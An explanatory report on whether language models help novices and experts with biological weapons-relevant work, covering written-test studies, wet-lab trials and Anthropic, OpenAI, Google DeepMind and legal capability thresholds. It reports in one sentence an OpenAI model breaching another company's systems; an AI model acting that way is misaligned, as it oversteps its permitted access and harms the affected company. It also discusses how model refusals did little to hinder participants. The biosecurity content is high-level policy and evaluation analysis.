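Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the original VCT study, o3 alone scored 43.8%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who could use o3 at any time scored 27.7% on a sample of 60 VCT questions. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492, almost twice the score of the novices who used them.

One reason is that the novices did not always trust the better answer. About 83% of them tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt when comparing answers from different models. But novices have little knowledge to check an answer against, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The choice of model probably mattered too. Participants spread their messages over several models, so even someone who copied every reply would have scored below the best model.

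The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, on which novices using models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add something on less structured questions. This may be true, but the result is weak evidence for it. Some participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The novices also had up to four hours and could search the web, while the models answered a single prompt.

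A model's benchmark score overstates what a beginner will get out of it today. But the risk could grow even if models don't improve, because beginners could gain a good deal by learning to use them better or by handing the whole task to an agent.

Safeguards seem to have done little to hinder the novices, although the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary implies. An AI system read the written comments of participants with models and found no sign of difficulty in getting dual-use information in 89.6% of cases. The summary describes this as participants reporting little difficulty, but some may have been refused and not mentioned it. The AI system's labels also seem unreliable, because it attached "LLM refusal" to 22% of the internet-only participants, who had no model that could refuse them. In addition, many of the questions come from tests whose writers avoided overtly hazardous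 material, so the models were less likely to refuse.

### The planning task that showed no gain

The long-form virology task comes closest in the study to planning a whole project. It has six parts, each building on the one before. Novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they gave every participant the scientific paper on which the task was based. Participants didn't have to find the right source, only understand it. Internet-only novices did far better on this task than on the others in the table, which suggests that the paper had already supplied much of what a model would have provided. The researchers also did not load the paper into the models, so a participant who relied on a model may have been working from different sources.

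Refusals may also explain the lack of a gain. When the researchers ran four models on the task without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts, so participants may have run into refusals as well. The small sample is another possible reason. Only about 15 people attempted the task, split between the two conditions, so a model would have to help enormously for the difference to stand out. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. This makes it hard to compare people with models, but it does not explain the lack of a gain, because both groups of people had the same incomplete instructions.

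If the paper is the main explanation, much of the benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information and putting it in a usable form. Beginners working alone would still benefit, because nobody gives them the right paper, but people who already know the literature would benefit less.

### Do beginners or experts gain more?

None of these studies measured uplift for both beginners and experts using the same model. OpenAI's experts gained more than three times as much as its students, but the students used the version that refused. RAND gave models to two teams with almost no knowledge of biology or of language models, and their plans came last and third from last out of 15. A model did not turn those people into competent planners, but RAND had no similar team working without one, so it is unknown whether the model helped them. RAND's highest-scoring team also lacked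 a background in biology, although its members knew language models well. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, a rise of 22.6 percentage points. Virologists who copied o3's answers would go from 22.1% to 43.8%, a rise of 21.7 points. The gains are almost the same in percentage points, but the novices' score rises more than fivefold while the virologists' only doubles. The virologists would still score well above the novices, and they would probably do better than copying, since they can recognise some of o3's mistakes.

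For risk, the level of ability people reach with a model's help matters at least as much as how much they improve. A large relative gain for beginners is worrying if the task is easy enough for them to finish with that help, because there are so many beginners. If the task is harder, a smaller gain for people who already have training could matter more. None of these studies tests Chan and colleagues' idea that people with basic university training gain the most. The technically trained participants in the 2026 study come closest to that group, but they had different tasks from the other participants, and most had little or no background in biology.

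### What a written answer can show

The grade for an answer written with a model's help may partly reflect the model's work rather than the person's. Novices with models wrote answers about 38 words longer and slightly less clear than those of the internet-only group, and Zhang and colleagues think these answers often contained text copied from the model. OpenAI had a similar problem with its completeness score, which rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. A model tends to list every detail, whereas a person searching the web may find a detail and understand its importance but not write it down. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from better note-taking.

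Novices using models also had trouble telling whether their answers were correct. When they said they were 100% confident, their average score was only about 45%. Without models it was about 35%, so models improved people's judgement of their own answers but left them badly overconfident. Overconfidence matters more in a real project than on a test, because a single mistake could waste weeks of work.

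People with similar scores can fail for different reasons. Walsh points out that OpenAI gave participants who missed an early step no credit for the later steps, so a person who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule is reasonable because a real procedure also fails if an early step goes wrong, but the more knowledgeable person might need only one more hint. Walsh suggests that researchers compare the reasons for failure as well as the scores, which would also help them see which safeguards would be most useful.

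How much a written answer shows about what someone could do depends on the task. On ABC-Bench the answer is computer work, so a novice who scores well has done that part of the job. RAND's teams produced plans, and Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out a plan to be harder than writing one. OpenAI found that hazardous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. If so, models could greatly improve people's written answers without removing the main obstacle to an attack.

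## Do models help people in a real laboratory?

Language models probably help a little in a real laboratory. In the few trials that exist, beginners with language models got somewhat further with laboratory work than beginners with only the internet. The gain was far smaller than on written questions, and in the largest trial no more people finished the whole job with a model than without one. All the trials used models that are now at least a year old.

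### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest trial between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It summarised the trial in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

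The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

Hong and colleagues avoided two problems in earlier studies. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block hazardous exchanges, so refusals should have interfered less. The organisers also blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results. Only four people in that group later reported using AI for the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

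Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment, all without asking another person. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

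The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the table, the ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
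| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value that means no difference. Cell culture came closest to a significant result (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, chance would put the model group at least this far ahead about 6% of the time.

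That figure comes from the full analysis set, which includes all 153 people, with dropouts counted as failures. Hong and colleagues also analysed the "per-protocol" set, the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. In that set, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The full set is more reliable for judging whether models caused the difference, because it keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned. The per-protocol set is closer to the case of someone who persists, as a determined attacker would.

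Both P values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only whether models helped. Two-sided tests, which also allow for the possibility that models made people do worse, would roughly double the values, to about 0.12 and 0.05. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If models had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time. Still, models probably did provide a modest benefit in cell culture, since people who had them also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

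### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Someone who fails a task at the last step has learned more than someone who never starts, but both count as failures in a success rate. Hong and colleagues therefore split four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also passed the first five, so a few able people can put their group ahead at many steps. A fairer analysis counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. By this analysis, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Hong and colleagues had set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. More people with models reached it on three of these four tasks, but none of the differences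 was statistically significant.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, a statistical method that estimates the effect on each task partly from that task's own results and partly from the others, relying more on the others when a task has few successes. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with language models succeed 1.42 times as often as people with the internet alone, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 people in 100 would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with a language model, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 52.

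For all three core tasks together, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, although the ratio in the raw data was 0.79, because better results on other tasks pulled the estimate up. This is reasonable if help with one task tends to mean help with another, but that is an assumption, and Hong and colleagues chose this analysis only after the trial. The pooled figure of 1.42 is the best single estimate available, but it doesn't show that 1.42 times as many people finished.

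Differences between participants seem to have mattered more than which group they were in. Nine people in the internet group produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If those successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but five did. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture. We can therefore learn little from an average over all novices about the few most capable ones, who matter most for risk.

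### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It falls when there are fewer participants, when the effect is smaller or, as happened here, when hardly anyone succeeds.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people in each group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. If Hong and colleagues had been right, about 45 people would have finished. Only nine did, so the comparison between the groups depends on those nine people.

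In the internet group, which worked without models, 5 people finished and 71 did not. If models doubled those odds to 10 to 71, about 12% of the people with models would be expected to finish, or nine or ten of the 77. But given the five successes in the internet group, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 people with models had finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, so it would miss a real doubling almost two times in three. Its power to detect a tripling was 73%.

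The trial found no significant effect, but it could have missed a real one. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the true rate with models could be anywhere from 2% to 17%. The ratio that the planners expected, about 2.1, also lies within the interval. The trial therefore doesn't prove that models are useless in a laboratory, nor do the 21 steps out of 22 prove that they are dangerous.

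The trial is much more conclusive about how many novices can do the work at all. Four out of 77 succeeded, which suggests a true rate between about 2% and 13%, well below the 27% the forecasters had predicted. The great majority of novices could not complete the core tasks with mid-2025 models, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks.

### Why the models did not help more

Models of the same generation raised novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test about fivefold. The much smaller factor of 1.42 in the laboratory needs some explanation.

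One reason is that the models made mistakes. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but DNA assembly required them to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got the analysis or the materials wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

The participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. All of them had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups, and those in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Even so, 40% of that group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might be the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to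 rule out a benefit.

Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial was easier than an attacker's work in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, buy materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask anyone for help or study between sessions, and they had only 156 hours. It is unclear whether it was easier or harder overall. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, particularly for newer models or for systems that connect a model to specialised biology tools.

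### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none with laboratory experience, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five could use only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

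On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without. If o1 had made no difference, chance would give its users a lead at least this large about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had finished. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the group without o1, but its total and results table both imply two.) A chemical test then confirmed that three people with o1 and two without had made the right product.

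An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably hid some of the difference between the groups. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills. The paper claims only that the results are consistent with such an effect, and a study of ten people is too small to support a stronger claim.

The researchers' observations are more informative than the scores. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 and written answers seemed to solve this, but people then complained that the answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

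Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should focus on describing how people use a model rather than aim for statistical significance. Such descriptions are useful, since no success rate would have revealed the red button. But these studies still need a comparison group, because a volunteer confused by a chatbot might have been just as confused by a manufacturer's website.

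### The UK government's laboratory work

AISI has studied how people use models in the laboratory but has published few details. Its best-known figure is about whether non-experts could write feasible experimental procedures for recovering a virus. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of doing so compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer reported this under the headline *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, writing that it made success "almost five times more likely" and that AISI had tested the ability in a laboratory. Both descriptions overstate the result. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, odds 4.7 times higher would mean about 54% of the other group did, which is 2.7 times as many. AISI graded the procedures on a ten-point scale, and laboratory staff then tried out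 a selection to check the grades. The non-experts didn't have to carry out what they had written.

According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies show that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model. That alone does not show uplift, because the statement includes no figures for similar people without a model. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the novices who had internet access but no model succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard.

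AISI also found that current models were up to 90% better than human experts at providing troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments. Such advice could matter a great deal to a beginner who receives it at the right moment. The Active Site results are a reason to be cautious about that inference, because participants had access to strong models for eight weeks and still mostly failed. AISI intends to publish more of its laboratory results, and success rates for both groups would be the most useful addition.

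### Trained scientists and newer models

There is less evidence on whether models help people who already know how to work in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a routine method for copying DNA in harmless bacteria. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations at a time, scientists tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next set. The scientists contributed no ideas. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original method from the same amount of DNA.

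OpenAI's factor of 79 and Hong and colleagues' factor of 1.42 measure different things. Hong and colleagues compared people with a model to people without one, while OpenAI compared a new method with a standard one. No second team tried to improve the same method without GPT-5, and a good team might have found some of the same improvements. Most of the gain came from one simple change in how the scientists handled the cells, which by itself gave a factor of about 36. Many of the most promising variations looked weaker when the scientists repeated them. OpenAI also cautions that the gains are specific to this set-up.

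The project does show that a model can contribute useful new ideas when trained people do the physical work and report the results accurately. It did not test GPT-5 with users who could not carry out a step or who misreported what had happened. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who wants to work with cells, for example, is already used to careful manual work and keeping records. The Active Site trial could not test this idea properly because none of its participants had much experience of biology. Among them, earlier experience made no detectable difference to how much models helped.

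There appear to be no published randomised laboratory trials with trained scientists, and none with models released in 2026. Active Site has suggested repeating its trial with other groups, such as doctoral students, and with other skills, such as making chemicals. Trials of experts are harder to design because experts differ so much. One may have three years of practice with a technique and another twenty, so a small trial could easily put the better people in one group by chance. Having each person work both with and without a model would help, but what they learned the first time could affect how they did the second time.

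Laboratory trials are also slow compared with model development. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since the trial began. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large trials to find exactly where models help or mislead people, then turning those moments into tests for any new model. These tests would be much faster, but they would still rely on the assumption that people respond to a new model as they did to an old one.

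### Is tacit knowledge the main obstacle?

The low success rates might seem to confirm an older argument that analysts of biological weapons pay too much attention to information and materials, and too little to the practical skill and working relationships that make them useful. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes this argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), as does Kathleen Vogel in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). Both studied the history of biological weapons programmes and related research.

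The Soviet programme had plenty of money, thousands of scientists and detailed written procedures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how it still struggled to move work between sites unless people who had done that work before went along. She gives as much weight to organisation as to skill. Secrecy stopped colleagues from sharing what they had learned, and bad management wasted talent. On this view, a chatbot adds written guidance, which failed programmes already had.

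Brent and McKelvey argue in their 2025 RAND paper that safety assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. They point to people without formal training who taught themselves difficult technical work, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also argue that much of the skill people call tacit has just not been written down. Someone who knows the work can describe what success looks like at each stage, they say, and a language model can pass this on and answer questions about it.

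The Norwegian case is weaker support for this than it appears, because making explosives is chemistry, which Danzig thinks depends less on hands-on skill than biology does. The argument that much of the skill has merely not been written down is stronger, and the Active Site trial offers some evidence for it.

Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a language model, so a determined beginner can learn at least some of this supposedly tacit skill more easily than the historical argument implies. Participants preferred YouTube, which suggests that they learned much of the skill by watching and that language models were probably not the main source. A video can show how an experienced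 person holds a flask, a detail that no one may ever have put into words.

DNA assembly also complicates the argument. It was much harder than cell culture, partly because the models supplied wrong sequences and materials, which are failures of explicit knowledge. If wrong answers held people back more than clumsiness did, better models could remove the obstacle without teaching any manual skill. This is the best reason to doubt that the trial's results will hold for current models, which are considerably stronger on computer tasks of this kind.

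None of this evidence tests the half of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that concerns organisation. Active Site's participants had a working laboratory, were paid to take part and did not need to work in secret. An attacker would have none of these advantages. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of weapons development less well than the laboratory side, which most evaluations cover.

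The two sides are partly talking about different things. Brent and McKelvey are most convincing about a single technical task that one person can practise until it works. The historical cases are about whole programmes, which had to produce large quantities reliably and turn them into weapons. This difference matters less for a self-spreading virus, because an attacker would not need large quantities. Vogel, who sat on the advisory board of the Active Site trial, has helped make part of the argument testable by experiment. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still list tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

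In OpenAI's project, a robot supplied some of the manual skill. It turned written instructions into movements and carried out both the standard method and one of GPT-5's improved versions. The improvement was nearly as large as when human scientists did the work, a factor of 2.13 compared with 2.39. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies, and OpenAI thinks some of the shortfall came from subtle handling techniques that the robot did not reproduce. OpenAI has also connected a model to a large automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, as described in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. A beginner who hired such a laboratory would need much less manual skill, but its staff would have a chance to notice what the beginner was trying to make.

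## Where do developers and laws draw the line?

Anthropic and OpenAI each draw two lines in biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower line when it can substantially help people with basic scientific training make a known kind of weapon, and the higher line when it can help experts make a dangerous new one. Laws in California and the European Union name the harms they cover and leave most of the detail to developers. Hardly any of these policies and laws give a number for how much help is too much.

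### The parts of a threshold

A capability threshold has up to five parts: the people whose ability the model raises, the harm they could then do, the baseline for comparison, the amount of help the model gives, and what the developer must do once a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its lower threshold High. A model reaches it if it can give "novices" "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company.

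Changing any one of these parts changes the threshold. For example, a model that saves a trained virologist six months but leaves a beginner stuck would fall below a threshold based on help to beginners, but might be well above one based on help to experts.

The table compares the two OpenAI thresholds with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's two thresholds come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026. The policy calls them "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production, and Anthropic's system cards shorten these to CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's threshold comes from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which calls a capability threshold a "critical capability level".

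| Threshold | Whose ability | Towards what harm | Baseline | How much help | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated | "Significantly help" | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as Anthropic's current ones |
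| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Protections of the same strength, covering more uses; advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Security controls during development; misuse safeguards before release |
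| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat; for a model working alone, also a regulated biological one | None stated | "Enable", or do all the work | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind critical capability level | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Set scenarios, with no date | "Uplift" | A review of the safety case before general release; stronger security |

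Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" for results on early-warning tests. These are lower than the critical capability level, so a model can reach an alert threshold without reaching the critical level. They are meant to give the company time to look more closely and prepare safeguards before a later model, or an improved version of the same one, reaches the critical level.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. One is to enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous agents on the US government's list. The other is to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, once connected to laboratory equipment. The second covers regulated agents that already exist as well as new ones, so a fully automated model can reach the threshold even if the agent it makes is not new.

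### People and baselines

The lower thresholds concern people with some technical background, not complete beginners. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate STEM degree, and OpenAI requires a basic background in a relevant subject. Both definitions include people with university training in biology, who Chan and colleagues think may gain more from a model than novices do. The English and film graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study would probably not qualify under either definition. The undergraduates in the Active Site trial come closer to qualifying, but a model could still help a biology graduate more than it helped them.

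OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT. Fixing the date matters because publicly available tools keep improving. Suppose that 5 people in 100 could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 15 with today's chatbots and search engines, and 18 with a new model. The new model would help 13 more people in 100 than the 2021 tools did, but only 3 more than today's tools. A developer that compared each new model with the tools available at the time could release a series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last, without any of them appearing to make much difference.

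The drawback of a 2021 baseline is that nobody can give a trial's participants the internet of that year. Blocking AI tools, as Active Site did, comes fairly close, although scientists have since published more papers and YouTube has more instructional videos. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 allows some AI, because it is a world whose best models are those of 2023. Its definition of CB-1 gives no baseline, so it is unclear whether a model that only matches an older chatbot counts as giving significant help.

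### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

By March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model at this threshold needed ASL-3 protections against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state groups. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase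 the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

CBRN-4, which was new in that version, applied to models that could substantially raise the ability of "moderately resourced state programs" that already had expert teams. Ways to do this included designing new weapons, speeding up existing work, and sharply reducing the technical barriers. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require a stronger set of protections, ASL-4, which it had not yet defined.

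Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. CB-1 kept most of the wording of CBRN-3 but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It also applied only to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", a limit CBRN-3 did not have. Help with a crude chemical device that could injure a few people might have counted under CBRN-3 but would not count under CB-1.

The higher threshold changed more. It now covered help to "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", so a model could reach it without helping a government. But the potential damage now had to be "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas CBRN-4 had not specified any scale of damage.

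Anthropic also now commits to less at the higher threshold than it had expected to a year earlier. Instead of ASL-4, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It still thinks a developer at this point would probably need security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers, around the fourth level on a five-level RAND scale. But it lists this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the rewrite that some of the protections it had planned for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

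### Did version 3.3 raise the bar?

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the higher threshold again in version 3.3, and version 3.4 kept the new wording. A model now reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

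Footnotes clarify some of these terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading international programmes. "A small number" of specialists could mean hundreds, for example. The weapons could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

On its page listing each version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that it "revises" the threshold to follow the threat of concern more closely. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it instead calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and says that its arguments that earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes the passage and notes that this is Anthropic's own judgement, which outside reviewers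 might not share.

The new wording requires more help from the model, because a model can significantly help a team without replacing its best-qualified member. But it also counts weapons as bad as COVID-19, whereas before they had to be far worse.

Two hypothetical models show how the February and May thresholds differ. The first saves an expert team a year of work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist. If a year counts as significant help, this model is above the February threshold and below the May one. The second model fully replaces the specialist, but only for a new weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, so it is above the May threshold and below the February one. A pure clarification would not change either result, unless Anthropic had privately been reading the February wording as though it were the May wording.

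Its statement about past system cards is only partly convincing. If Anthropic had shown that a model could not significantly help any expert team, that would also have shown that the model could not replace a specialist. But showing that a model could not lead to anything far worse than COVID-19 does not rule out something equally bad. A model that is not enough help for a moderately resourced team might also be enough for a richer one.

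In practice, the change probably made the threshold harder for the next few models to reach. A model can usually assist experts usefully before it can replace the best of them, and the new threshold does not cover models at that stage. The lower requirement for harm would matter mainly for a model that could already replace a specialist.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds have changed less often. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, rated each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one category. The second version, from April 2025, kept only the high and critical levels. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats out of the main categories into a list of subjects for further research, almost a year before Anthropic dropped them from its weapons thresholds.

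OpenAI wrote the current wording when it believed that none of its models, even without safeguards, could pose severe risks in biology. That wording may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The immediate causes, however, were a possible critical threshold in cybersecurity and a breach of another company's systems by an OpenAI model.

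### How much help is "meaningful"?

OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful" in its definition of High, and Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" in its definition of CB-1. The companies also seem to use the two words interchangeably. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced the October 2024 version, refers to models that can "meaningfully assist" people with weapons, while version 2.1 of the policy uses "significantly help". OpenAI requires "meaningful" assistance in its biological threshold but describes High capabilities in general as ones that "significantly increase" existing risks.

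*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's second version, argues that the High threshold does not make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 100,000 novices tried, 10 would succeed in the first case and all 100,000 in the second. The definition also doesn't specify whether the number who succeed matters more than the increase over the baseline.

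Depending on how "meaningful" is defined, someone could use the Active Site trial to argue that mid-2025 models had reached the line or that they were nowhere near it. If it meant a rise of at least 40% in the success rate on a typical laboratory task, the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 would just qualify, although its interval is wide enough to include no benefit. If it meant that at least half of novices could finish the core tasks, the 5.2% who did so with models would fall far short.

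Both companies do use numbers elsewhere in the same documents. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For AI systems that speed up AI research, one of its tests for Critical is whether the same progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's corresponding threshold refers to a doubling in the rate of progress.

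The difference is probably that a company can measure how long its own research takes, but nobody can count how many attacks a model would enable. Even a numerical threshold can be unclear. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable.

The current wording of CB-2 avoids part of the problem because it depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, which is more definite than whether it helps significantly. But a proper test would have to compare a team that has the specialist with one that has only the model, on a project that no one can carry out.

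### Thresholds in law

Companies base their thresholds on what a model can do. Laws also use thresholds based on the size of a possible harm and on the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers can estimate before training begins.

The best-known computation threshold for biology was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers had to report on matters such as security and safety tests, but the order did not require them to restrict a model just because it exceeded a threshold.

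The lower figure was aimed at biological design tools. The higher figure applied to chatbots trained mainly on ordinary text, however much virology they had learned. Computation is also only a rough measure of knowledge, because a developer with better methods or data can get the same ability with less computing.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

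SB 53 does not define "expert-level", which describes the help a model gives rather than the person who receives it. Several models already outscore virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so their answers might count as expert-level in the ordinary sense. But they would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if there were also a material risk that their help would contribute to mass casualties.

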